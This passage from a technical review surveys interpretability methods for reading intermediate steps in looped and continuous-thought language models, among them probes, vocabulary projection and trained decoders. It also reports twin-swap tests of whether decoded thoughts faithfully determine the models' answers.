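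The state can also keep changing after its top word has settled. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) observed that the scores of candidate answers in both Huginn and Ouro keep changing after the leading answer matches the final choice. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions from Huginn's states, and the probes improved sharply over about the first ten of the model's iterations. So the state gains information about the answer as the model loops, though this could be gradual refinement rather than a series of steps.

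### Small looped models with known steps

It is hard to know which intermediate results to expect in a pretrained model. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small looped model from scratch on invented facts, so that every two-step question had one known intermediate entity. If Alice's son is Bob and Bob's wife is Carol, the question "Alice, son, wife" should lead through Bob to Carol. The model ran its layers twice.

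After the first loop, vocabulary projection at the token for "son" gave the intermediate entity a probability of 1.000. Yet the model answered only 71.1% of new questions correctly, and 8.3% when it had seen the facts individually but never in a two-step question. Fu and colleagues then mixed the state at that token about equally with the embedding of the state's most probable word, and accuracy rose to nearly 100% on both sets of questions. The original state encoded the intermediate entity, but in a form that the second loop often couldn't use.

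Bob is readable here for much the same reason that Coconut's numbers may be. The model also trains on the single fact "Alice, son, Bob", so it learns to predict Bob at exactly the same token after the same text. Training scores that prediction only after the second loop, so Bob's appearance after the first loop is still a finding.

*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports the opposite for a 30-million-parameter model trained on chains of up to 21 invented facts. The model correctly answered 334 of 340 new questions with one to ten steps. The typical number of iterations it needed rose from one to four as the chains grew longer, as expected if longer chains required more work. But the intermediate entities were not readable through the vocabulary at any iteration.

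These results may not conflict, because Lam-Muir followed the token at which the model answers, while Fu and colleagues found Bob at an earlier token. Reading the state once per iteration also misses some steps. A model that finishes a ten-step chain in four iterations averages 2.5 steps per iteration, so several entities could appear and disappear between readings, though that wouldn't explain why none of them appeared in any reading.

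In a follow-up, *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) trained linear probes on states from before the model had reached its answer. The probes identified the coming answer 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for an untrained model. The states therefore contained some information about the answer before it was readable as a word, but the effect is small and was shown only for final answers.

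### Do written solutions make the difference?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered and verified whole solutions from most of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers, while Lu and colleagues couldn't clearly identify one intermediate digit in Huginn. This difference, along with Liang and Pan's tests of CODI without written solutions, suggests that steps are easier to recover from models trained to replace written ones. But Coconut and Huginn also differ in architecture and accuracy, and the two groups used different tests.

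Judging by Ouro, a model's intermediate concepts can be readable even if it never learned to replace written steps. Ouro did learn to predict words at the end of each loop, however, which keeps its states close to the vocabulary. More generally, readability may depend on whether training ever requires the model to produce the intermediate result in words at that point in the computation. Training on written equations requires this of Coconut, and training on single facts requires it of Fu and colleagues' model. To test the role of written solutions directly, one could train the same looped model on arithmetic with and without them, then compare the states on problems that both versions solve.

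### Why a step might not show up

Huginn may compute no intermediate results. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that looped models can simulate a chain of thought, but Huginn may never have learned to. This would explain its low accuracy on three-number arithmetic and its wrong answer to the currency riddle, where "Italy" was missing. It is a weaker explanation for the 67 questions that Huginn got right.

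The model may not have needed separate steps on those questions, since an expression like (5 + 1) + 1 is simple enough to remember or to solve in one pass through a few layers. The results on early decisions make this explanation plausible for easy questions, but it can't account for Lam-Muir's ten-step chains.

The remaining possibility is that Huginn's intermediate results are present in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode. One lens decoded Huginn's fourth layer as nonsense while another decoded it as numbers, and Ouro's early loops looked empty until Wang and Reid changed the target. Readouts of looped models can evidently miss a lot, but this doesn't show that they miss intermediate results in Huginn. Even the Jacobian lens can only find what has its own token and is currently influencing the next word.

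Lu and colleagues propose activation patching as a next step. It could distinguish between these explanations if the experiment doesn't rely on the vocabulary. An experimenter could average Huginn's states at the closing bracket across questions that begin with (1 + 6), (9 − 2) and (7 * 1). The average blurs the original numbers but keeps their shared result, 7. The experimenter would put this average into the run on (2 + 4) * 3, whose answer is 18, and hold it there for all the remaining iterations, since Huginn would otherwise restore the original state from the prompt. They would also have to blur the 2 and the 4 so that the model couldn't add them again.

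If the answer changed to 21 and no lens showed a 7, the model would be computing the result in an unreadable form. If copying the complete state from (1 + 6) worked but no average did at any token or iteration, the model would probably be passing on the original numbers without adding them first. The experimenter could check whether the task needs several iterations by stopping the model after one and seeing if its answer is already correct. Huginn may solve too few longer expressions for these tests to work. A better place to start would be the small looped models trained in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), whose recipe Lam-Muir followed. Those models handle longer chains of facts when they run for more iterations.

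## Decoders trained to translate thoughts into language

A trained decoder can write out a whole step such as "10 × 3 = 30", whereas vocabulary projection shows only single tokens. The decoder is a language model that receives a thought in place of a word embedding. It learns to write the text that the thought replaced, usually a step of the reference solution. Some methods also train the reasoning model to make its thoughts easier to translate.

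### What the decoder may be adding

A decoder that is itself a language model can calculate 10 × 3 = 30, so if it sees Carmen's question, it can produce a plausible first step whether or not the thought contains the 30. Withholding the question only partly solves this, because the decoder can still calculate 30 if the thought preserves the 10 and the 3.

A decoder can do well at answering questions about hidden states by recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed this for hidden states from ordinary text in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about these states, such as what currency is used in a country mentioned in the text. The trained decoder was right 64% of the time on average over six kinds of fact. The original model also scored 64%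 when it was given the text instead of the hidden states. When the original model answered from text reconstructed from the hidden states, it matched or beat the trained decoder on four of the six kinds of fact.

Swapping thoughts between problems tests whether the decoder's text comes from the thought or the question. If the decoder is given the question from one problem and a thought from another, and still outputs a step from the first problem, such as 10 × 3 = 30, the text came from the question. Experimenters can also withhold the question from the decoder, or apply the same readout to a model without thoughts to see how often the right numbers appear anyway.

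None of these controls detects a decoder that redoes the arithmetic from numbers preserved in the thought, but the model's wrong answers can help. In Bailey's problem, the model answered 140, apparently because it added 40 to 100, so a faithful translation should contain that mistake. A decoder that wrote 100 − 40 = 60 would be either solving the problem itself or reporting a calculation that the model didn't base its answer on.

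### Asking questions about a thought

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes decoders that answer any question about a model's hidden states in plain language. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers in the MATS training programme tested them on ordinary hidden states. When asked what number a model was about to give for an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, even when the true answer was −8,369. The researchers also took hidden states at identical words after complete and incomplete versions of a puzzle, and asked the oracle whether information was missing. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. On politically censored topics, it did as well or better without any hidden states.

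iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, an informal write-up, applies the idea to continuous thoughts from a public CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. The hardest part was finding training data, because nobody knows the correct description of a thought. The experimenter used three tasks: predicting the final answer early, predicting how removing a step would affect the answer, and reconstructing the question from the thoughts and the answer. The resulting descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". Asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle named 72, the final answer. The experimenter blames the tasks, which all involved the final answer. CODI's thoughts rarely show that answer in vocabulary projection, so the oracle may have done the last calculation itself.

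In a companion project, *Cocoracle*, the developer syvb trained Coconut on three-digit addition, with written steps such as "7+5=12 write 2 carry 1", then fine-tuned the same model to translate hidden states from the middle of its network at each latent step. With GPT-2 large, the fine-tuned model recovered 6.9% of the steps exactly, versus 0% for a random baseline. The Coconut model solved only 45% of the problems in this mode, so some of its thoughts may not have contained the right step.

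Linear probes on a smaller GPT-2 model identified the first token of each step every time. syvb takes this as a sign that the thoughts contain the information and the decoder fails to recover it. But in this notation the first token is a digit copied from the question, so the probes don't show that the thoughts contained the results of the additions.

### Training thoughts to be translated

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, trained one model both to reason in thoughts and to translate them. For a question $q$, thoughts $z$, written solution $r$ and answer $a$, their basic loss is

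$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a \mid q, z) \;-\; \frac{1}{|r|}\log p(r \mid z),$$

where $|a|$ and $|r|$ are lengths in tokens. The second term doesn't include $q$, so the thoughts must carry whatever the model needs to write the solution. The first term does include $q$, and nothing in the loss requires the answer to depend on the part of $z$ that the translation uses. A model could store a solution in its thoughts for translation and get its answer another way.

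In one example from the paper, Tom's ship sails from 1 to 4 PM at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the model is asked how long the return takes. The translation correctly gives 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30, 30 ÷ 6 = 5, but the model answers 2. Either the thoughts contained the correct result and the model didn't use it in its answer, or they contained only the starting numbers and a plan, and the model did the arithmetic while translating.

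With Llama-3.2-1B, the best version scored 42.5% on GSM8k, compared with 64.1% for written reasoning. Removing the translation term from a simpler version lowered its score from 35.0% to 34.0%, so making the thoughts translatable didn't reduce accuracy on this test and raised it only slightly.

Zhao and colleagues tested the faithfulness of translations with a model that answers questions about images. GPT-4o rated how well each translation agreed with the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.5 for correct answers and 0.24 to 0.27 for wrong ones. A faithful translation should agree with wrong answers too, because it should show how the model reached them, so the gap suggests that the translations explain the model's mistakes poorly. The researchers instead interpret the gap as evidence that the translations reflect genuine reasoning.

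On a set of visual maths problems, their model scored 0.21 on this measure, compared with 0.17 for Heima, an earlier method that uses a separate decoder for each thought. They attribute the higher score to the shared weights, but the two methods also train the thoughts differently.

Decoders also fill in details that are missing from the thoughts. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a decoder for discrete codes, not continuous thoughts, that gets the arithmetic right but sometimes writes "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". These errors are harmless in a word problem and easy to notice by checking the question, but an invented calculation would be harder to detect.

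### Thoughts built from written solutions

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) reports the most detailed tests of a trained decoder. Its method, FLaRe, first creates a code for written solutions and then trains a model to produce that code from a question. A thought is a block of eight vectors of 512 numbers each, which the model refines together instead of one after another.

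An encoder based on Llama-3.2-1B compresses a solution written as equations into the eight vectors, and a decoder based on Llama-3.2-3B learns to reconstruct the equations from the vectors alone. During training, the researchers randomly replace some of the encoder's input tokens and add noise to the vectors, so that nearby sets of vectors decode to the same solution.

A separate model then learns to move from random noise $\epsilon$ to the code $\bar{z}$ of a correct solution. For a time $t$ between 0 and 1, it receives the question and the mixture

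$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar{z},$$

and learns to predict the direction $\bar{z} - \epsilon$. To solve a new problem, it starts from pure noise, takes 20 small steps in the directions it predicts, and writes the answer from the question and the finished thought. In a second stage of training, the model generates thoughts for new questions and learns from those that decode to the right answer. This stage also trains the whole refinement process to produce thoughts that lead to correct answers.

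A more precise code can lower accuracy. In an early version, increasing the number of vectors from 8 to 32 let the decoder reproduce 99.4% of solutions exactly, up from 96.8%, but accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. Ouali and colleagues explain that every detail in the code is one more thing the model has to generate from the question.

A 3B decoder gave better results than a 1B one, possibly because the encoder could leave out details that the larger decoder could recover. In the final model, the decoded solutions end in the right answer for 62.6% of test problems, while the model itself answers 59.1% correctly. The decoder doesn't see the question, but it generates the solution token by token and can turn a slightly wrong code into a well-formed calculation. Some of what it writes may therefore come from its own arithmetic.

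### Intermediate results in the right order

Ouali and colleagues measured how much of a solution they could read by counting the GSM8K problems for which every intermediate result in the reference solution appeared in the right order. They included PCCoT, a method related to CODI that refines all its thoughts together over three rounds. All the models are based on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model | How the researchers read it | All results in order (%) |
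|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, first stage | Trained decoder | 46.0 |
| FLaRe, second stage | Trained decoder | 48.6 |
| CODI | Top word of each thought | 38.5 |
| Coconut | Top word of each thought | 19.1 |
| PCCoT | Top word of each thought | 7.8 |
| No thoughts, six pause tokens | Top word at each pause | 3.8 |

Random numbers of the same length matched at most 0.3% of the time. The 3.8% figure comes from a model trained to answer directly, without written solutions. The model that Aswal and colleagues trained with pause tokens and Coconut's stages would be a harder baseline because it often showed intermediate results without any continuous thoughts.

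FLaRe differs from the other methods in both its thoughts and its much stronger readout, so the comparison does not separate their effects. FLaRe's test is also stricter, because its decoder must write each number exactly, including the final answer, while the other methods only have to match a number's first token. Training a similar decoder on CODI's thoughts would show how much of the ten-point gap comes from the readout.

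### The twin test

A readable solution may still have no effect on the answer. To test this, Ouali and colleagues paired each question with a copy in which one number is different. In one problem, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. The solution is 9 × 2 = 18, 18 + 3 = 21. In the copy, Ann is 8, so the solution is 8 × 2 = 16, 16 + 3 = 19.

They ran each model on the twin, saved its thoughts, and inserted them into the run on the original question. An answer of 19 matches the inserted thoughts, and 21 matches the original question. For written reasoning, they inserted the twin's correct solution. The table gives the results for 824 pairs, in percent. The last column covers only the pairs where the model answers both questions correctly when nothing is inserted.

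| Model | Keeps the original answer | Neither | Follows the twin | Follows, if both solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.2 | 2.5 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| FLaRe, first stage | 8.7 | 51.6 | 39.7 | 91.4 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 15.0 | 47.7 | 37.3 | 76.1 |
| CODI | 19.8 | 48.4 | 31.8 | 68.4 |
| PCCoT | 20.8 | 51.6 | 27.7 | 62.3 |
| Coconut | 29.5 | 63.2 | 7.3 | 19.2 |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much the answer depends on the thoughts, because a thought that leads to a wrong answer on the twin can't be expected to produce the twin's correct answer elsewhere. By this measure, FLaRe depends on its thoughts more than the other latent methods do. Its second stage of training raises accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1% but makes the answer depend less on the thoughts. Inserting thoughts from an unrelated question reduced accuracy to 5.9% after the first stage and 21.6% after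 the second, which also suggests that the later model relies more on the question.

### Reading the thought and following it

Ouali and colleagues then combined the two tests, using only the pairs where the changed number alters an intermediate result. In Ann's problem, the reading succeeds ("reads") if the inserted thought shows 16, and the answer follows the thought ("follows") if the answer is 19. The figures are percentages of pairs.

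| Model | Reads | Follows | Both | Reads, when it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0 | 44.1 | 40.5 | 92 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 81.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 | 95 |
| CODI | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 | 40 |
| PCCoT | 32.7 | 34.9 | 13.5 | 39 |
| Coconut | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 72 |

The last column is "both" divided by "follows". When FLaRe's answer follows the inserted thought, the decoded text shows the twin's values in over 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for CODI. But FLaRe's text shows those values in 81% of all pairs, so its rate would be about 81% even if the text and the answer were unrelated.

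When the reading misses the twin's values, the second-stage FLaRe model still follows the twin in 12% of pairs, compared with 32% for CODI. A failed reading is therefore a better sign in FLaRe than in CODI that the thought won't determine the answer.

Even when a thought is read successfully, the answer may not follow from it. In about 40% of pairs, FLaRe's decoded text shows the twin's intermediate result but the answer isn't the twin's, mostly because a later step in the thought is wrong. In Coconut, the thought shows the twin's values in 45% of pairs, but the answer follows in only 9%, so the readable values rarely determine the answer.

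### Steering the answer without showing it

In 24% of all these pairs, CODI gives the twin's answer even though the vocabulary reading doesn't show the twin's intermediate values. The question still gives Ann's age as 9, so the information that she is 8 can only come from the inserted thoughts. A thought can therefore change the answer without those values appearing in its vocabulary reading.

This test used only the top word, so the missing number might rank second or third. The thoughts might also carry the 8 instead of the 16, with the model multiplying only when it writes its answer. Or CODI's extra network may amplify a part of the thought that barely affects the word scores. A decoder trained on that network's output could help distinguish these explanations, especially if it were tested on both members of each pair.

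Trained decoders can also miss information that influences the answer. When the second-stage FLaRe model refines its thought for only one step, the decoded solution is correct for 36.6% of problems, but the model answers 56.7% correctly. The model scores only 39.3% with no thought and 47.3% with an average thought, so the one-step thought must contain problem-specific information that helps the model, even when the decoder can't turn it into a correct solution.
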